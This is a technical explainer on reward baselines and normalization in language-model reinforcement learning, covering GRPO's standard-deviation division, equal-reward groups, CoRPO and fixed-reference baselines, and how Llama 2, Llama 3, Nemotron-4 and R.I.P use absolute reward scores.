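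| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9, −10, −11, −10 | −10 | 0.707 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |
| 9, 8, 7, 8 | 8 | 0.707 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |
| 0.01, 0, −0.01, 0 | 0 | 0.00707 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |

The first two groups differ by an offset of 18, which subtracting the mean removes. The third group has differences a hundred times smaller, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in size. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the third group's largest advantage to 1.39.)

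Subtracting the mean does little harm, because it shrinks the average update without changing its direction. Each response's own reward is part of the mean, so with G responses the average update is multiplied by 1 − 1/G, which is three-quarters for four responses. With two responses, subtracting the mean leaves half the difference between the scores, so GRPO is close to P3O before it divides by the standard deviation.

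Dividing by the standard deviation discards information that preference data do provide. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best response should beat the worst 88 percent of the time in the second group, but only 50.5 percent of the time in the third. GRPO still reinforces both best responses equally. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, the third group's update is mostly noise, applied at full strength.

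### The cost of dividing by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards because it gives each question a different weight and so biases the update. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct responses. It is small when the language model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight.

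In large groups, the divided update maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. Under this objective, an increase in p from 1 to 2 percent counts about four times as much as an increase from 50 to 51 percent. This is a bias if the developer wants the highest average accuracy, but one who cares most about hard problems might prefer it.

The effect is smaller in the group sizes developers often use. In a group of eight with 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.50 when half the responses are correct and 0.33 when only one is correct or only one is wrong. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights of such groups differ by a factor of at most 1.51. In a group of 64, the factor can reach 4.

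Fractional rewards remove this limit. Li and colleagues trained language models to recommend films, books and music in reply to Reddit requests. A natural reward for a recommended title is the share of respondents who suggested it. Suppose 40 people answered a request, and only one of eight generated lists has, at a given position, a title that any of them suggested. The reward for that title is 0.025 if one person suggested it and 1 if all 40 did, but the advantage is 2.65 in both cases because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the reward. Li and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a single vote by as much as the number of respondents. Film requests had about five respondents on average, with a median of two.

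One run with fractional rewards failed, with the trained model's divergence from its starting point rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another fractional-reward run, on a different language model and with added controls on list length, was stable and did about as well as a run with 0/1 rewards. Recall, the share of people's suggestions that the lists contained, differed by 0.08 percentage points between the two, which could be chance. Li and colleagues therefore describe the amplification as a worst case.

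They also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which would preserve differences in size between groups. With their 2-billion-parameter model, dividing by each group's own standard deviation worked better for both kinds of reward. The objection to dividing within groups is sound in theory, but these results do not support dropping that division everywhere.

To address this, Li and colleagues kept the division and used 0/1 rewards, counting a title as correct if anyone had suggested it. The earlier method had scored each list against one randomly chosen person's suggestions. Switching to everyone's suggestions, and sampling each request equally often, raised recall by 0.8 to 1.6 points after 2,000 steps. Most of this gain probably came from pooling the answers, since averaging them did about as well. On the film data, pooling also cut the share of comparisons in which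 every list got the same reward, from 55 percent to 12 percent.

### Groups with equal rewards

When every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from that group. If a language model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G independent attempts are all right or all wrong is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If a model has a 0.25 probability of solving a problem, the chance that four attempts all get the same reward is 32 percent. The share of groups with equal rewards is usually higher across a real dataset, because many problems are either very easy or very hard for the model. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of 800 groups from one training run had equal rewards. Every answer was wrong in 55 percent of the 800 groups and right in 14.5 percent.

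Nie and colleagues subtract a fixed 0.5 from the reward instead of the group mean, then double the result. A correct response therefore gets an advantage of 1 and an incorrect one gets −1, or A = 2r − 1. When all four answers are wrong, each gets −1 instead of 0, so training makes them less likely and moves probability to other answers. They prove that, on average, the updates from all-wrong groups raise the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. The proof assumes that the responses come from the current model and that training has no clipping and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

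They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested it on 1,319 others. Their comparison method, which they call DrGRPO, subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, but the original Dr. GRPO omits that division.

| Responses per group | Group mean | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5 percent. With four responses per group, the worst of seven runs with the fixed reference scored 64.6 percent, while the best of seven with the group mean scored 30.6 percent. With eight responses, fewer groups should have equal rewards, and runs with the group mean scored nearly as high as those with the fixed reference.

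The 45-point gap with small groups probably exaggerates the difference in mathematical ability. In a separate check on 200 of the test problems, Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens. The untrained model averaged 81.4 percent, the group-mean model 85.3 percent and the fixed-reference model 93.2 percent. The untrained model solved only a quarter of the problems in the main test, where it may have run out of space or given its answers in the wrong format. Much of the gain in that test could come from correcting these failures. The fixed-reference model still did better in the separate check, but that check used only one trained model per method.

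The result also did not hold reliably on harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the fixed reference scored 36.8 percent and the group mean 31.8 percent, with four responses per group and one run each. With eight responses per group and three runs each, the fixed reference averaged 29.3 percent and the group mean 32.3 percent. The three fixed-reference runs ranged from 21.4 to 43.4 percent.

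#### Missing signal or more noise

Groups with equal rewards are not as clearly a problem as they seem, because the average update already accounts for them. Before the division, using the group mean with four responses gives three-quarters of the full average update at any success rate, as mixed groups make up for the equal ones. Nie and colleagues calculate that at a success rate of 25 percent, the average update for their group-mean method is about 70 percent as large as for the fixed reference. That difference seems too small to explain why one method learned so much more.

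Noise is a more likely explanation. Each parameter update in the four-response runs used only four groups. If 69 percent of groups have equal rewards and groups are independent, 23 percent of updates contain no signal, and many others depend on a single group. Nie and colleagues similarly argue that the number of contributing groups is the important factor. They also tested a method that gives equal-reward groups a weak signal. Its average update was smaller than the group-mean method's, yet it reached 45.9 percent.

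A developer can also reduce the number of equal groups without using a fixed reference. Larger groups help, as the table shows, but require more computation. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, resamples until it has groups with both correct and incorrect responses. Nie and colleagues did not compare their method with DAPO, so it is unclear which uses computation better.

### Failed responses with positive advantages

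GRPO can give an incorrect response a positive advantage when rewards are graded, but not when they are 0/1, because a reward of 0 cannot be above the group mean. Suppose seven of eight responses are wrong and get −1, and the eighth is badly wrong and gets −2. The mean is −1.125, so the seven wrong responses each get an advantage of +0.125 before dividing by the standard deviation, and training makes them more likely.

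Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent this by setting a minimum for the baseline:

baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean).

With a threshold of 0, the seven wrong responses each get −1 and the eighth gets −2. Once the group mean rises above the threshold, the method works like GRPO again and scores correct responses relative to one another.

Garg and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. The model rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward was 1 if it rated the correct solution higher by at least three points and 0.5 if it did so by one or two points. The reward was −1 if it rated the two equally or the incorrect one slightly higher, and −2 if it rated the incorrect one much higher. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18 percent of the responses were failures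 with positive advantages.

The effect on accuracy was small and mixed. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts at each test problem.

| Training data | Test data | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO scored about 1.5 points lower than GRPO on the kind of problem it trained on and 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on the other kind. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalizes better because it learns more from discouraging failures and less from reinforcing whatever already works. They also report that late in training, GRPO's accuracy on hard coding problems fell from 87.0 to 81.7 percent while CoRPO's rose from 75.6 to 80.9 percent, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. These trends fit their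 explanation, but CoRPO still finished slightly behind. The gain on coding after training on mathematics is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

Reinforcing failures can also raise the average reward. If −1 really is better than −2, making the seven responses more likely at the expense of the eighth is an improvement. It becomes a problem if the model then settles on mediocre failures before it finds a correct response, or if the difference between −1 and −2 is just noise in the reward.

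### Constant baselines that made little difference

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of baseline hardly mattered when they replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0 or 1, using 0/1 rewards. A baseline of 0 gives only correct responses a nonzero advantage, so the model learns by reinforcing them, while a baseline of 1 gives only incorrect responses a nonzero advantage, so it learns by discouraging them.

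Rahman and colleagues trained on science problems, once with 8 training examples and once with 1,024. In both cases, the two constant baselines gave about the same single-attempt accuracy as the group mean. They show this with learning curves, without exact figures, so small differences are possible.

The theory predicts this result, since a constant baseline does not change the average update. The large gap in Nie and colleagues' experiment needs more explanation, and several differences between the two settings could account for it:

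- Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. If those problems were spread evenly over the 15 levels, about 18 percent of groups of eight would have equal rewards at the start of training, compared with 69 percent in the run that Nie and colleagues logged.
- Their batches contained 64 prompts, so a few groups without signal would matter less than in updates based on four groups.
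- They updated the model only on responses from its current version, which limits the effects of clipping.

The group mean also did much better with larger groups in Nie and colleagues' own experiment. Together, the results suggest that a fixed reference helps most when groups and batches are small and many prompts are too easy or too hard. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

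The result is little evidence about CoRPO, because the failure that CoRPO corrects cannot happen with 0/1 rewards. The result also covers only single-attempt accuracy. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study of mathematics problems in which learning only from failures did better, mainly when the model had several attempts at each problem. A baseline could therefore affect the variety of a model's answers without changing how often its first answer is right.

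### The threshold that a fixed reference needs

The fixed-reference methods restore the level of the score, which GRPO discards. Nie and colleagues' method requires a label for whether each response is correct, and CoRPO requires the lowest reward that a correct response can have. Problems with checkable answers provide both. For example, when a model judges two solutions, a positive reward means that it rated the correct one higher, so 0 is an obvious threshold.

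Preference-trained scores have no such threshold, because the comparisons don't determine each prompt's offset. Suppose a developer applies CoRPO's baseline, with a threshold of 1.2, to the three responses to prompt A.

| Offset | Scores | Group mean | Baseline | Advantages before any division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8, −0.2, −1.2 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 | 1, 0, −1 |
| −3 | −1, −2, −3 | −2 | 1.2 | −2.2, −3.2, −4.2 |

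If the offset is 3, the threshold has no effect even when all three responses are bad, and if it is −3, training discourages all three even when all are good. The best response still gets the smallest penalty, and if the threshold always sets the baseline, the average update is the same as with any other constant. But individual updates become noisier, and the threshold no longer serves its purpose of separating successes from failures.

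Garg and colleagues say that their guarantee makes sense only when correctness is objective, and that comparing responses within a group suits preference-based reward models. They do not settle how to choose the threshold when rewards are poorly calibrated. They advise setting it near the score that would mark a correct response on a well-calibrated scale, and near the model's average reward on problems of medium difficulty. A developer can measure the average reward directly, but finding the score that marks a correct response requires labels for which responses are acceptable.

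Quantile rewards would not supply the threshold either, because they rank a response only against the model's own responses to the same prompt. Rho and Lee's option to reject every response could supply one, and so could the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point of their cost model. A logical experiment would be to combine a reward that has such a threshold with CoRPO's baseline on tasks without checkable answers. The developer would have to collect new labels as training changes the model's responses, because a threshold that separates good from bad responses at the start may not do so later.

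## How published training pipelines use reward scores

Developers have used the absolute level of reward scores in large projects for years, with both preference-trained and rating-trained reward models. Their papers show that these practices were workable, since the finished models were good enough to release, but rarely show that using the level helped. Testing that would require a second training run with the same recipe but without the threshold, or with the prompt offsets removed, and few developers report one.

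### Setting a reference mean to zero

Two early OpenAI projects set the zero point of their reward scores by adding a constant. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on preference comparisons between summaries, then shifted its scores so that the dataset's human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, also used preference comparisons to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and shifted its scores so that example answers written by their labelers averaged 0. They justified the shift by noting that it doesn't change the reward model's loss.

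Subtracting the same mean from every score leaves prompt offsets in place. Suppose the reference answers to prompts A and B are equally good but score 1.0 and 4.0 because of an offset. Subtracting their mean of 2.5 gives −1.5 and 1.5, which average 0, but a threshold of 0 would accept B's reference and reject A's. Reference centering would instead subtract each prompt's own reference score.

Neither project needed the scores to be comparable across prompts for this step, because both used them in PPO, where adding the same constant to every score mainly affects how noisy the early updates are.

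### Llama 2's safety cut-off

Training for Meta's Llama 2 chat models relied much more on the level of the scores. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models trained on preferences, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During reinforcement learning, a response received its safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. A sigmoid had converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so the cut-off corresponds to a raw safety score of −1.73.

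On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe (precision), but the cut-off caught only 55 percent of all unsafe responses (recall). The tags on risky prompts provided some protection against the unsafe responses it missed.

Precision would be lower where unsafe responses are rarer. If half the test responses were unsafe, these figures imply that about 7 percent of the safe ones fell below 0.15. If only 5 percent were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 30 percent. A false alarm does little harm here, because the response is still rewarded for being safe, but an application that blocked every response below the cut-off would block many good ones.

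The switch can also make an offset matter within a single prompt, because offsets cancel only when the rewards for all of the prompt's responses come from the same reward model. Suppose an unsafe response receives its safety score of 0.14 as its reward, while a safe but unhelpful response to the same prompt receives its helpfulness score of 0.10. Training then favours the unsafe response. If the helpfulness model scored every response to this prompt 0.05 higher, the order would reverse.

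The safety model learned the absolute level of its scores partly from annotators' labels of whether responses were safe. Meta added a loss term that used these labels alongside the comparisons, much as Dai and colleagues did for their cost model. In Meta's ablation, the extra term helped a fixed cut-off catch considerably more unsafe responses but only slightly improved accuracy on pairs. The ablation changed only the loss, so it is better evidence for training on safety labels than the success of Llama 2 is.

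### The best response to each prompt or the best in the pool

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in this kind of training. OpenAI's WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 all used it, and successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Developers have not published clear details of the fine-tuning that follows. Lambert describes both selecting the highest-scoring responses for each prompt and selecting them from a pool across all prompts, but doesn't recommend either.

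Lambert's companion code includes an experiment that fine-tunes a language model on its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, using either the highest-scoring answer to each problem or the highest-scoring answers overall. Each selection rule has a control that uses the same number of randomly chosen answers. If a reward-selected run doesn't beat its control, the reward model or the sampled answers are not providing a useful signal.

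These controls test whether the scores help at all, but not whether their absolute level helps. Another run could test this by subtracting each problem's average score before applying the pooled rule.

#### Selection within each prompt

Dong and colleagues used the per-prompt rule in RAFT with a preference-trained reward model that ordered 75.5 percent of held-out pairs correctly. The outcome depended on the responses available. When they fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on its own selected responses, its average reward on test prompts rose from −1.23 to 0.21. Training it on selected responses from the stronger LLaMA-7B raised the average to 0.74.

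RAFT has an optional penalty that makes its ranking depend on the reward's scale. The penalty lowers a response's score if fine-tuning has made that response much more likely than it was under the initial model, and RAFT then ranks responses by the penalized scores. For example, suppose two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, with penalties of 1.5 and 0. The totals are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second response ranks higher. Multiplying the reward scores by 5 while keeping the penalties the same makes the totals 8.5 and 5.0, so the first response ranks higher. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt would still not change the ranking.

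#### Both rules in Llama 3

Llama 3's developers used a preference-trained reward model both to choose among responses to the same prompt and to filter fine-tuning data (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). They first picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt, typically from 10 to 30 candidates. When they later cleaned the fine-tuning data, they counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a version of Llama 3 gave it the highest possible grade.

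The top-quarter rule is a form of pooled selection, so an excellent response to a prompt with a low offset may miss the top quarter. Such a response can still be selected on its grade, but the grades cannot remove a poor response to a prompt with a high offset. Dubey and colleagues report that the two signals often disagreed and that combining them found the most good examples in an internal test. They do not report how dropping either signal affected the trained model.

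Llama 3 is therefore a prominent exception to the advice to use preference-trained scores only for relative filtering within a prompt. Its use of these scores is consistent with the evidence from *Poolwise* that their absolute level can be useful, but it doesn't show how much this step contributed to Llama 3's quality.

#### Rising thresholds

Gulcehre and colleagues' ReST fine-tunes a model on translations that score above a cut-off, and raises the cut-off from one round of fine-tuning to the next. Its main reward model, Metric X, was trained on human ratings of translations, so its scores had an absolute scale from the start. Raising the cut-off makes sense because a better model produces more translations that pass the previous cut-off. The simplified version of ReST in *Beyond Human Data* uses binary rewards, so it doesn't need a rising cut-off.

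### Nemotron-4 340B

Nvidia used one reward model for several purposes in developing Nemotron-4 340B. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), this reward model learned from the HelpSteer2 ratings to predict five grades for each response, which the developers could combine into one weighted score. They preferred this design to pairwise training because they found it better at separating helpfulness from features such as length, and at scoring small differences between similar responses.

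The project depended heavily on automatic quality control. Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples in the whole alignment process, half of them for fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. Language models generated more than 98 percent of the data for fine-tuning and preference training.

| Use of the reward score | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing the preferred response to a prompt | Order within the prompt |
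| Setting how strongly training should favour that response | Size of the gap within the prompt |
| Dropping synthetic conversations below a threshold | A level across prompts |
| Dropping pairs whose preferred response is poor | A level across prompts |
| Comparing average helpfulness on two sets of prompts | A level across prompts |

A language model generated the synthetic conversations by playing both the user and the assistant over three turns. The reward model then scored each conversation, and the developers dropped those below a preset threshold. They don't report the threshold's value or compare training with and without this filtering.

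#### Why a winning response can still be too poor to use

The preference pairs show why a developer may need an absolute score even when a ranking has already identified the better response. When Nvidia first trained with direct preference optimization, the model became less likely to write either response in a pair, even when the preferred one was good. To limit this, Nvidia added a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response, so that response needs to be good, not just better than the other one.

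The absolute quality of the preferred response matters because the model learns to imitate it. If both responses to a prompt are wrong, the less wrong one may still be useful in a comparison, but the model should not learn to copy it. So where there was no correct answer to check against, the developers used the reward model to find pairs with a good preferred response. This left 160,000 examples. A later stage gave imitation less weight and filtered less strictly, which left 300,000.

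That later stage, called reward-aware preference optimization, also used the gap between the two reward scores. Ordinary direct preference optimization keeps pushing the responses apart, whether the rejected one is nearly as good or far worse. The new loss gives the model a target instead. It is smallest when

β·[log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

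where y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model at the start of the stage. The left side measures how far training has shifted the model towards y₁ and away from y₂. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 requires the odds of y₁ over y₂ to rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7. A reward gap of 0.5 requires a factor of exp(5), or about 150.

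Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the right side unchanged, but multiplying them by a constant changes the target. The developers ran three rounds of this training and report that the model kept improving. This result supports using the reward gaps, but it doesn't show whether the quality filter's cutoff was set at the right level.

#### Comparing the difficulty of prompts

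Nvidia also used average scores to compare its synthetic prompts with real ones from a large collection of chatbot conversations. The language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct answered both sets. Its responses to the synthetic prompts had a higher average helpfulness score, which the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* takes as a sign that the real prompts were harder.

This reading is plausible, but it assumes the reward model is equally strict with both sets. If the real prompts were longer, some of the difference could come from the bias against longer prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in many reward models. Human ratings of a few hundred responses from each set would help settle the question.

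### Preference pairs that need no reward score

Some recent recipes build preference pairs without scoring the responses. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams, which both released their models in 2025, independently took the chosen response from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a weak model, Qwen 3 0.6B. The idea is that a reliable difference between the responses matters more than which models wrote them.

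The method labels the pairs without a reward model, so there is no offset to correct. But it provides no way to check whether the strong model's response to a particular prompt is good, or whether the prompt is worth training on.

Other recipes ask a strong language model to rate the responses. UltraFeedback, an influential dataset of this kind, paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The ratings are absolute scores, but this pairing uses only their order within each prompt. A developer who kept the ratings could also use them to drop prompts for which every response was rated poor.

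### Filtering prompts by their worst response

*R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed published test of a related filter. The method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, removes whole prompts before preference training. It is based on the hypotheses that an unclear or incomplete prompt tends to produce poor responses, and that those responses tend to vary widely in quality because the language model has to guess what the user wants.

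For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from WildChat and had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each. ArmoRM, a rating-trained reward model, scored the responses. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They then kept a prompt only if it met three conditions:

- The rejected response scored above the median for rejected responses.
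- The rejected response was longer than the median.
- The gap between the chosen and rejected scores was smaller than the median.

The condition on the rejected score works only if scores for different prompts share the same zero point. If prompt A's worst response scores 0.0 and prompt B's scores −0.5, a cut-off of −0.2 keeps A and drops B. Adding 3 to all of B's scores would let B pass. The gap between the chosen and rejected scores would still be 2.0 for both prompts, so offsets don't affect the condition on the gap. That condition does require a given difference in score to mean the same thing for each prompt.

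#### Gains on public benchmarks

Yu and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train on the unfiltered prompts and on the filtered ones. The table gives the results for each. AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-adjusted win rates.

| Language model and data | Source of scores | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | ArmoRM | 20,000 → 4,538 | 48.4 → 57.8 | 37.9 → 43.1 | 41.5 → 45.6 |
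| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | ArmoRM | 40,000 → 17,725 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | Llama 3.1 405B as judge | 16,837 → 5,999 | 40.1 → 44.3 | 41.1 → 42.5 | 42.5 → 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 10,161 → 5,081 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |

Filtering helped in all twelve comparisons. Training on fewer prompts does not explain the gains, since unfiltered sets of various sizes did worse. But not all of the gains come from reward scores. On HelpSteer2, the best version filtered prompts only by the length of the rejected response, not by the human ratings.

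Changing the pairs without removing prompts helped much less. Yu and colleagues replaced the worst response with one at the 25th percentile of the scores for the same prompt, which raises the rejected score and narrows the gap for every prompt. The change left the AlpacaEval win rate almost the same, at 48.2 percent, and raised Arena-Hard from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5. The larger gains from filtering therefore seem to depend on which prompts remain.

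#### Separating the level from the gap

Yu and colleagues also tried each filter by itself. They measured the average ArmoRM score of the trained model's responses to 470 validation prompts. The table shows each filter's best result among the cut-offs they tried.

| Filter | Prompts kept | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.1831 |
| Chosen response's score | Top 75% | 0.1841 |
| Average score of all responses | Top 50% | 0.1849 |
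| Gap between chosen and rejected scores | Smallest 50% | 0.1854 |
| Rejected response's length | Top 40% | 0.1859 |
| Rejected response's score | Top 40% | 0.1880 |
| All three conditions | 23% | 0.1898 |

Filtering by the rejected score worked best, and both the level and the spread of a prompt's scores may contribute to the gain. The rejected score equals the prompt's average score, which includes the level, minus the distance from that average down to the worst response. That distance, like the gap, measures how much the responses' scores vary. Filtering by the rejected score gained 0.0049, compared with 0.0019 for the average score and 0.0024 for the gap.

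The same reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the pairs, filtered the prompts and judged the results. Prompt offsets cancel in this comparison, but its other biases do not. The results differed on HelpSteer2, where the scores came from human ratings. Filtering by the rejected response's rating or by the rating gap gained only 0.0022 to 0.0024, while filtering by length gained 0.0055.

With only the conditions on the rejected response's score and length, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 57.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, 42.3 on Arena-Hard and 45.5 on WildBench. Adding the condition on the gap raised these scores to 57.8, 43.1 and 45.6. Most of the improvement came from the first two conditions, but these runs don't separate the effect of the score's level from that of length.

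#### What the filter removed

GPT-4 rated each prompt without seeing any responses, which provides a check from outside the reward model. About 32 percent of the unfiltered prompts counted as low quality. Filtering by the rejected score alone reduced this to 8 percent, compared with 14 percent for length and 26 percent for the gap. ArmoRM's scores for the worst responses therefore contain information about the prompts, although the prompts GPT-4 rates highly may not be the most useful for training.

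The method also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had refused to answer on safety grounds in at least one of three attempts, about 12 percent of the original set. Yu and colleagues explain that rejected responses to unsafe prompts tend to be short and score low.

Removing these prompts may not make the trained model safer, and it removes pairs that could teach the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Nemotron's developers kept unsafe prompts in their preference data for this reason, but removed them from the supervised fine-tuning data. Yu and colleagues did not include safety in their reward and say that their method still needs a safety evaluation.

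#### The same cut-offs on new prompts

Yu and colleagues set their cut-offs at the medians of the first dataset, then reused them elsewhere. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they kept 44 percent of the prompts instead of 23 percent. The stronger model probably wrote better responses, but it also wrote 32 per prompt instead of 64. The worst of 32 responses usually scores higher than the worst of 64, so more prompts would pass even if the two models were equally good. A developer who changes the number of samples should therefore recalibrate the cut-offs.

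They also used the filter to create new prompts. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct generated 20,000 prompts from examples in the unfiltered WildChat set and another 20,000 from examples that had passed the filter. The cut-offs on the rejected response's score and length kept 34 percent of the original WildChat prompts, 81 percent of the prompts based on unfiltered examples and 94 percent of those based on filtered examples. A rule that kept the top half of each set would not have shown this difference.

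Higher pass rates did not consistently produce better models. In the set with the 94 percent pass rate, removing the 6 percent of prompts that failed raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.6 to 60.2, but lowered Arena-Hard from 43.7 to 42.1 and WildBench from 44.8 to 42.5. It would be surprising if so few prompts had such large and opposite effects, so some of the change may come from variation between training runs. That variation would also make the size of the gains from filtering less certain. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of each gain is reliable.
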